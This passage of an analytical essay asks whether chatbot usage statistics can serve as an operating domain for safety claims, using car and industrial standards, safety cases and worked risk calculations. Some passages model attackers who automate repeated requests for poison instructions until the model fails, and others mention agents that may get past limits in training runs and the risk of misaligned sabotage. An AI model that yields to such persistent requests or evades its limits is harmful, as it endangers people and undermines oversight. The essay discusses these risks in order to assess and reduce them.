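N is the number of messages a day, uᵢ the share of messages that belong to use i, fᵢ the chance that the model fails on one of them, and sᵢ the average harm from a failure. For example, with 2.5 billion messages a day and invented figures for two uses:

| | Use A | Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 5% | 1 in 1 million |
| Messages a day | 125 million | 2,500 |
| Chance of failure | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
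| Failures a day | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| Harm per failure | 1 unit | 1,000 units |
| Expected harm a day | 12.5 units | 250 units |

Use A is 50,000 times as common as use B, but B causes 20 times as much expected harm. Testers who allocated prompts by usage share alone would send almost all of them to A. They would find no failures there, because they would need about 10 million prompts to see one, compared with about 10,000 in B.

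The share of B is hard to measure, however. This table shows the expected harm for every share that is compatible with a given sample, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Cases of B in the sample | Plausible share, per million | Expected harm from B, units a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 1 million messages | 0 to 3 | 0 to 750 |
| 1 in 1 million messages | 0.025 to 5.6 | 6 to 1,400 |
| 10 in 10 million messages | 0.48 to 1.8 | 120 to 460 |

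B is more harmful than A as long as its share is above one in 20 million. Finding one case in a million messages makes it likely that B is more harmful, but doesn't prove it. Finding ten cases in 10 million proves it, provided that the other two factors are right. Readers can't do this calculation with OpenAI's Signals tables, because a share this small rounds to zero.

The other factors may be even less certain. Testers can measure the failure rate for B with tens of thousands of realistic prompts, if they know what realistic prompts look like. The severity of 1,000 is a value judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one grave harm. If that number could reasonably be anything from 10 to 10,000, a bigger usage sample can't show which use deserves more attention.

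### Messages, people, sessions, hours and actions

Total harm can be estimated by counting either messages or conversations, as long as the frequency and the failure rate use the same unit. Mixing units can cause large errors. Suppose a model encourages a user's delusion in one of every 1,000 conversations, and the conversations average 60 messages. Multiplying the number of messages by 1/1,000 would overestimate the harm sixtyfold. This mistake is easy to make because OpenAI publishes shares of messages, while many safety tests score whole conversations.

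When people compare rates of harm, the unit affects which use looks more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people each have five hour-long companionship sessions in one week, with 60 messages per session, and three of them come to serious harm. In the same week, 10,000 people each ask about a medicine dose in a three-minute session with two messages, and two of them come to equally serious harm.

| Serious harms | Companionship | Medicine doses | Higher rate |
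|---|---|---|---|
| Per million messages | 10 | 100 | Medicine doses |
| Per 1,000 hours | 0.6 | 4 | Medicine doses |
| Per 1,000 sessions | 0.6 | 0.2 | Companionship |
| Per 1,000 people | 3 | 0.2 | Companionship |

Per person, companionship is 15 times as dangerous as questions about doses, although it is a tenth as dangerous per message. A developer who ranked the two by harms per message could overlook companionship, which harmed more people.

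The same choice arises with cars, where ISO 26262 lets analysts rate exposure either by the share of driving time or by how often a situation occurs. Starting the engine takes far less than 1 per cent of driving time but happens on every journey, so it would be E2 (low exposure) by the first measure and E4 (high exposure) by the second. The choice should depend on how the failure does harm. A fault that has no effect until someone starts the car can cause harm at every start, however brief, so frequency is the better measure for it.

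Musa and Williams similarly let engineers count failures per "natural unit", such as a phone call, a transaction or a page of output, when that suits the product better than time. With language models, engineers would count a chatbot's wrong doses per answer, emotional dependence per person, and an agent's file deletions per action.

### Exposure that responds to the model

The main objection to using frequencies in this way is that exposure to a language model depends on the model itself. A car's brakes don't affect how often it rains, but people bring a chatbot more requests, and new kinds of requests, when it gets more capable or cheaper. When it refuses a subject, some people take that subject to another product, so the subject's share of the first company's logs falls even if the harm doesn't.

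Cars have this problem to some extent. Drivers who trust their cruise control are more likely to leave it on along an exit ramp, so a better system may increase exposure to its remaining faults. But unlike drivers, who don't look for ramps where the radar fails, people who want a forbidden answer from a chatbot search for a prompt that produces it, and may publish that prompt when they find it.

Suppose 100 people want instructions for a poison, and the model gives them in one of 10,000 attempts. If last month's logs show one such message from each person, the formula predicts 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 successes. Now suppose that each of them uses a program that repeats the request until it succeeds or has tried 10,000 times. If the attempts are independent, each person's chance of success is

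1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 63%,

so about 63 people get the instructions. The formula is still correct afterwards, because these people will have sent about 632,000 messages between them. But nobody could have predicted that number from last month's 100 messages.

An improvement to the model also has less effect than the formula suggests. If the developer halves the failure rate, the attackers send about 787,000 messages and 39 succeed. Successes fall by 38 per cent rather than 50, because exposure has gone up. If one of the attackers publishes a prompt that works half the time, the earlier average failure rate no longer applies.

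Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which aims to prevent hostile people or conditions from harming the system. Khlaaf recommends safety methods for the harms that a model can cause and notes that these methods can include threats from attackers as a type of hazard. Frequencies from logs are much better suited to the accidental hazards in such an analysis than to the deliberate ones.

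A parent who asks a model about a dose isn't trying to make it fail, and won't repeat the question 10,000 times until it does. Exposure to accidental harm in common uses like this one usually changes slowly enough for developers to measure, and the measurement doesn't have to be exact. OpenAI's two conflicting figures for seeking information in June 2025 differ by a factor of only 1.3. Failure rates and severities can easily differ between uses by factors of 100 or more, so an error as small as 1.3 would seldom change which uses rank highest. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* makes a similar argument for ordinary software, that a usage profile with errors is far better than none.

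Errors in a profile can still make a prediction wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes how Bell Labs tested a large industrial system according to its expected profile. When the system's reliability in a user trial differed from the forecast, the engineers attributed the gap to differences in operational profile and changed their test process. A chatbot developer can make the same correction for accidental harms, but it works poorly against attacks because the attackers would also change what they do.

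The reply therefore holds for questions about doses but not for poisoners. For deliberate misuse, a developer should follow the cautious rule from software safety and assume that someone will try. The useful measurements are then the time, skill and money an attacker needs to succeed, and the damage that would follow.

### Frequencies in current risk assessments

Developers' assessments of catastrophic risk already work roughly this way. Buhl and colleagues explain that the companies' safety frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities and set thresholds beyond which a model needs more protection. In their example of a safety case, the central claim is that the model can't cause serious harm even if it attempts to, and if that is true, it doesn't matter how many people ask it to.

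But the objective in the same example is a chance of catastrophe below one in 10 million a year. The evidence consists of capability tests, experts' opinions on where the thresholds should lie, outsiders' attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and forecasts of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. None of this evidence measures use, and one in 10 million can't be calculated from it, so experts have to judge whether it justifies that figure.

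In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic did not put a number on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It called this risk very low but not completely negligible. Usage logs can be used to measure how often people give a model access to important systems, but not how often the model would misuse that access, so a judgement in words is more honest than a number made by multiplying guessed probabilities.

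Tests of everyday failures rely more on usage data. For the GPT-5 system card, released with the model in August 2025, OpenAI checked facts in answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic. It found that the standard GPT-5 model gave 44 per cent fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Because the prompts reflect real use, common topics count for more than rare ones, and the average could improve while a rare, dangerous kind of answer got worse. If questions about drug doses made up 1 per cent of the prompts and their error rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

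OpenAI has also built tests from real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. It warns that the error rates in these tests don't represent average traffic. The rates are useful for comparing models on difficult cases, but multiplying them by 2.5 billion messages a day would not predict the number of failures.

The method of Williams and colleagues, in which an unreleased model continues real ChatGPT conversations, comes closest to the formula. Because the conversations occur in their natural proportions, each kind of failure gets the right weight for the period the conversations come from. The researchers still have to judge how severe each failure is, and the method can't show how users would have reacted to the new replies or which new requests a more capable model would attract.

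A developer without access to such conversations could also simulate the users, but Suh and Chang found that simulated users keep traces of their training data. When pairs of simulated users had the same goals and talked to the same assistant, a classifier still identified, well above chance, which dataset each had been trained on. The more easily the classifier distinguished two datasets, the worse simulated users trained on one tended to perform when tested on the other. A developer could use such a classifier as an inexpensive check before trusting failure rates measured with simulated users.

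European law uses frequency mainly as a measure of reach. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This count, which doesn't cover what those users do with the model, is one of the criteria the European Commission can use to decide that a model poses systemic risk, which brings stricter duties.

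The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that helps companies comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, and to monitor their models after release. The code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. But companies can express their estimates in words, in a matrix or in numbers, and the code doesn't specify a unit for counting usage or a method for deriving a probability from it.

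Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Attackers or the model itself would cause most of these harms, so past frequencies are a weak guide to them. Frequencies are a much better guide to wrong doses, which are not among the four risks.

The International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries write for governments, uses frequencies to estimate exposure to an everyday risk. Its 2026 edition converts OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania into about 490,000 vulnerable people a week, assuming 700 million weekly users. This figure measures only exposure. To estimate how many of these people ChatGPT harms, researchers would also need to know how often it makes their condition worse, and compare them with similar people who don't use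 it.

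## Whether observed usage can stand in for an operating domain

Usage frequencies can help a developer estimate accidental harm, but an operating domain has other purposes. Testers use it to decide what to cover, and users can learn from it where the maker's safety claim stops. The system, or the person operating it, can check whether conditions are still inside it. It also divides responsibility between maker and user. Usage data can partly serve the needs of testing and checking, but it does very little to establish where the safety claim stops or who is responsible.

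### The jobs of an operating domain

Logs are most useful to testers, who can learn from them which uses are common and how people phrase their requests. Experts would struggle to write an equally realistic list. But an operating domain has limits, and testers can concentrate on conditions near them. DRIVE PILOT's testers could try the car at its top permitted speed, near dusk or in light rain. A usage sample has no such limits, and testers can't rely on rarity to find the dangerous conversations, because the rarest may be perfectly safe and a deadly one may belong to a common category.

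A driver can read that DRIVE PILOT works only on designated highways. Knowing that practical guidance makes up 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT messages does not help a parent find out whether OpenAI has tested its answers on children's medicines. OpenAI could publish a list of tested uses with the failure rates it found. Usage data could help it choose which uses to include, but it would still have to decide what to promise. Most of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed also wanted a description of conditions just outside the domain, where the system performs worse but remains safe. For a chatbot, these might include general information about a medicine without a dose.

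DRIVE PILOT can check its position before it takes over. A monthly usage study can show that the mix of uses has changed, but only after the conversations have ended. A classifier could act during a conversation, but someone would first have to define which uses it should accept, and that definition would itself be an operating domain.

Usage figures bear only indirectly on responsibility. Now that OpenAI has reported that over 5 per cent of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, it can hardly claim later that it didn't expect such use. But reporting the figure doesn't commit OpenAI to answering healthcare questions safely, or show which mistakes would be the user's fault.

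### The argument for usage data, premise by premise

A developer who wanted to use observed usage in place of a domain would need four premises:

- The developer measures usage well.
- It has tested the model on a mix of uses that matches the measured one.
- Future use will resemble past use.
- Any use it hasn't measured is harmless, or its safeguards catch it.

If the tests also found few enough failures, the developer could conclude that the model is safe enough in actual use.

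The measurements are good enough for broad, common categories but much worse for hazards, because the published categories don't separate a question about a sedative for an 84-year-old from ordinary requests for advice. Better access to the logs would solve only part of this problem. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that even deployment records may contain few examples of important tasks, and that users' feedback may cover only some outcomes.

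Developers can test on a matching mix, and it is worth the effort. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. Suppose that nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier set. The expected score is then

0.9 × 90.9% + 0.1 × 55.2% = 87.3%.

For a user with the opposite mix, it is 58.8 per cent, so the second user sees more than three times as many wrong answers from the same model.

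Matching the categories isn't enough, because a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. In an experiment Zhao describes, changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This was the largest difference the researchers found, in an old and fairly small model, so current models may vary much less. The result is still a good reason to test with real conversations instead of one tidy question per category.

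The premise that future use will resemble observed use holds for a few months at most. At least 21.6 per cent of the mix of topics in ChatGPT use changed in 26 months, and attackers change their requests as soon as the model refuses them.

The premise about unmeasured use is the weakest. Even if a sample of a million ChatGPT messages contains no case of some use, that use could still occur 7,500 times a day. The developer would therefore have to rely on safeguards and use other evidence, such as the results of attacks by skilled testers, to show that they work. Usage data would add little to this part of the argument.

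The premises are much easier to defend for a narrow product. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that answers billing questions and can't change anyone's account. The company would accept a given version only if it was 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing conversations would end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice about a bill. If testers drew conversations at random from the expected use, 119 without a serious failure would be enough, since

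0.975¹¹⁹ = 4.9%.

The threshold is hypothetical and would be far too lax for doses of medicine. Zhao also treats reliability as separate from safety, which needs its own hazard analysis. Usage data still work better in this example because the company has already fixed the customers, task, version and period for which the claim holds, so it has defined most of an operating domain before counting any conversations.

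### "Proven in use"

Industrial safety engineers already have rules for arguing from past use. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, lets them use a component that nobody has assessed under the standard if its record shows it is "proven in use". According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety arguments, ISO 26262 also refers to field monitoring as a source of statistical evidence for reusing a component.

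The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". A company using the component needs records of the component's hours in use and firmware versions, and a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. It must also show that the new application is clearly comparable with the old one. Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, says that if the conditions of use differ in any way, the claim also relies on further analysis and testing.

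Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive similar conditions mathematically. A software fault is always present but causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. If inputs arrive at random, and each fault is rarely triggered and independent of the others, failures occur at a roughly constant rate. Engineers can then estimate the future rate from past hours of operation. This reasoning no longer holds if the pattern of inputs changes, some failures go unrecorded, or the software changes. Because of that last condition, they say that a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.

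The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight in 1996 because it used a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4 under different conditions. Engineers had reduced their testing of the subsystem because of its good record on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, which produced a value that the software couldn't handle, and both the main and backup computers crashed.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a known failure before the first overdose. Even the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 would have required 300,000 hours. One fault appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so a gradual change in how they used the machine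 exposed a fault that had been there from the start.

A general chatbot has far more use behind it than the Therac-25 had, but it does badly on the other conditions:

| Condition | General chatbot | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Enough past use | Easily met | Met after some months |
| Unchanged system | Broken by each new model, prompt or filter | Possible if the company keeps one version |
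| Unchanged use | Roughly true of common uses, for a few months | More likely, because the task is fixed |
| All failures recorded | No, since few users report them and logs end early | Partly, since the company can check the bills |
| Inputs that don't seek out faults | Broken by attackers | Mostly true |

On volume alone, ChatGPT would pass within a day. Even if each of its 2.5 billion daily messages took only a second to answer, they would add up to nearly 700,000 hours of operation. That experience would count only for the version in use, and Zhao counts the system prompt, filters and request routing as parts of a version, along with the model.

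Engineers also disagree about how well these rules suit ordinary software. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) wrote that many of the people who maintain IEC 61508 found the criteria unsatisfactory. Martyn (2013) replied with a proposal that a safety assessor certify, after any failure or change, whether the safety case still holds. If it doesn't, the owner would have to show by other means that the system is safe or withdraw it from service. That rule could work for a billing assistant updated twice a year. The developer of a chatbot that changes every few weeks could follow it only if assessors worked much faster, or if they and the developer agreed in advance which changes are too small to need certification.

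### One domain per application, or one broad safety case

Khlaaf would not accept overall usage as the basis for a safety claim about a general model. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no standard procedure for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf wants language models to be treated the same way, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The proposed taxonomy begins with 17 areas of application, including law and human health. Within each area, assessors consider the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk.

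This approach suits a hospital that builds a product on a model, because the hospital knows its patients and can restrict what the product does. It is harder to apply to an open chatbot. In the earlier example, the daughter moved from a question about a sedative to a message for the pharmacy, and the chatbot could not have kept her to one area without refusing ordinary requests. A developer that followed Khlaaf strictly would have to split its chatbot into several restricted products or make no safety claim for uses it hasn't assessed. Usage data could help the developer decide which areas to assess first.

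Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case for an advanced model will tend to have a broad scope, even though they consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. They expect developers may have to write narrower cases for specific applications as models become more capable. But they think better methods might make a broad scope defensible, which would benefit developers and the public.

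The scope can exclude some uses, such as medical diagnosis, but the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent them. Usage data are valuable here because they can prove an assumption wrong. If a safety case excludes diagnosis but the logs show thousands of people a day describing symptoms and asking what they have, the exclusion does not hold in practice.

The two positions mostly concern different harms, so they are closer than they look. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case rests on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe, whoever uses it, so its scope can be broad. One of Khlaaf's examples is an image classifier that misses skin cancer on darker skin, where the danger depends on who uses the system and for what. A developer can reasonably use a broad case to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe, and separate assessments for harms that depend on use. This division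 may not last, because Buhl and colleagues expect arguments from inability to stop working as models gain dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to argue either that the model won't use those capabilities to do harm or that their safeguards hold against everything people try.

### Deriving a domain from data

A third approach is to calculate the operating domain from data recorded during operation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center for systems whose conditions are too complex for experts to describe in full.

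Each recorded situation becomes a point described by numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed. The method merges duplicates and gives every remaining point an "affinity" function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. In one dimension, the affinity of a new situation x to a recorded point i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−d²/2w²),

where d is the distance between them and w is a width. The method uses wider functions where recorded points lie close together and narrower ones for isolated points. It then combines the affinities into one score:

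α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A situation one width away from a single recorded point scores 0.61. If it is one width away from each of two recorded points, it scores 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. The situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers hold back some of the recorded situations and use them to choose a threshold that should exclude no more than a given share of future ones, such as 10 per cent. If they also have examples that must stay outside the domain, they narrow the nearby functions until those examples get low scores.

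They tested the method on data for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, they used 622,110 recorded states and a threshold of 0.9923, so a new state would need about six recorded states one width away to qualify. More than 99 per cent of the test points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the test points that belonged there, and 46 per cent for the horizontal part, because the recordings had not covered large parts of the domain. The method mostly erred by rejecting points inside the domain, which is better for a safety system than accepting points outside it.

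Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the main limit, which is that the result shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. An unsafe condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the domain unless someone labels it. They also haven't tested what happens when operation differs from the recorded data.

To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer could replace the flight data with embeddings of conversations, such as the lists of 768 numbers that Clio uses. Distances would then be much harder to interpret. Ten metres of altitude is a fixed physical distance, but a question about giving a child 5 millilitres of a medicine would probably get almost the same embedding as one about 50 millilitres. The number of dimensions is another obstacle. In a test with five dimensions, sparse data and a threshold fixed at 0.5, the derived domain overlapped the true one by at most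 3 per cent with the method's usual width setting and by up to 59 per cent with another. With 768 dimensions, the data would be far sparser.

Usage shares also add little to the method, because it merges duplicates and so counts a thousand identical requests as one. It needs individual conversations, which developers don't publish. Someone also has to decide which conversations belong in the domain, because including all of a developer's logs would include the poisoners' questions.

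A more promising use would be to build the region from conversations in which testers have already judged the model's replies safe. A low score would then mean that a new conversation was unlike anything tested. This would detect untested use, but it wouldn't define an operating domain, because a high score wouldn't guarantee a safe answer. A threshold that excluded 10 per cent of ChatGPT's messages would mark 250 million a day as untested, and one that excluded 0.1 per cent would still mark 2.5 million.

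### Objections and replies

Usage data describe what people do with a chatbot, but they don't establish what it should be used for. If thousands of people ask for sedative doses, that is a reason to test the chatbot's answers, not evidence that the answers are safe. Usage data can still help developers define an operating domain, since car makers also develop domains by studying use. One practitioner in Heyn and colleagues' study starts from a use case and investigates the conditions in which it occurs. Another starts from a draft domain, then adjusts the domain and the use cases until they fit each other. A chatbot developer could work in the same way from its logs, but it would still have to decide which conditions to include, as the engineers do in both examples.

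A new model has no usage record. The best available option is to test it on its predecessor's conversations, as Williams and colleagues did. The developer can then release it to a small group and compare their use with the old record. This approach works for familiar requests, but less well when the new model has a new tool. The developer also can't learn from the old record how the new model behaves, only how people use such models. Zhao cites researchers who found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

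Developers hold the data, so outsiders can't check most of the premises. Under the 61508 Association's policy, the company that uses a component needs its own evidence and keeps overall responsibility even if a supplier carries out the assessment. A hospital can gather its own evidence for a product it has built on a language model, since it can keep logs and check its patients' outcomes, but a member of the public can't do this for ChatGPT. Independent auditors with access to the logs could check many of the premises. Until developers give them that access, a regulator should give a safety argument based on private usage data less weight than one whose analysis outsiders can repeat.

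Finally, some of the serious agent incidents disclosed in 2026 arose in tests or training runs, which no usage report samples. A developer could have perfect figures on customer use and still learn nothing about these risks. A domain written only for the released product would miss them too, so the gap doesn't favor either approach. Developers could fill it by writing a separate domain for internal runs, covering the networks an agent may reach, the tools it may use and the conditions under which staff must stop it. That should be easier than writing one for a public chatbot, because the developer chooses the tasks and controls the computers. The developer would also need records of what agents do in these runs, since an agent may find a way past the limits.

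### Weaker roles for usage data

The evidence best supports using observed usage to choose test cases. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten in the same time. Without usage data, testers could spend most of their effort on faults that hardly anyone will encounter.

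They still need extra tests for uses where one failure could kill. Usage shares can correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose that questions about medicines make up 1 per cent of messages, but testers devote half of their 10,000 tests to them:

| | Share of use | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Everything else | 99% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |

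The model failed in 0.55 per cent of the tests, but the estimated rate in actual use is

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.109%.

The developer gets a realistic overall figure, and a much better estimate for medicines than 100 proportionate tests would have given. An error in the usage share affects only the overall figure. If medicines really made up 2 per cent of messages, the overall figure would rise to 0.118 per cent and the estimate for medicines would stay the same.

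Usage data can also trigger a review. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating a safety case at regular intervals or after events such as the discovery of a new way around a model's safeguards. Their example safety case allows further training that uses up to 10 per cent of the original computing power, and requires a new case beyond that. A developer could add limits on use. If its case excludes medical diagnosis, for example, it could promise a review once more than one conversation in 1,000 includes a request for one. That rate would produce about 1,000 such conversations in a random sample of a million, with a sampling error of about 32, so a clear breach would be easy to detect. The developer should set the limit before it sees the figures, and state who has to act and how soon. Such a trigger would be useless for a request that occurs once in 100 million conversations, so for requests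 that rare, a single confirmed case should prompt a review.

Detecting use outside the tested mix is less certain, because unusual conversations are mostly harmless and dangerous ones can look ordinary. A developer that blocked everything unfamiliar would refuse many people with unusual hobbies and might still answer a poisoner whose request reads like a novelist's. It would do better to have testers examine a random sample of the unfamiliar conversations each week, with the users' permission or after removing personal details. If 50 of 1,000 were about caring for elderly relatives, the testers could add that use to the test set and ask pharmacists to check the model's answers.
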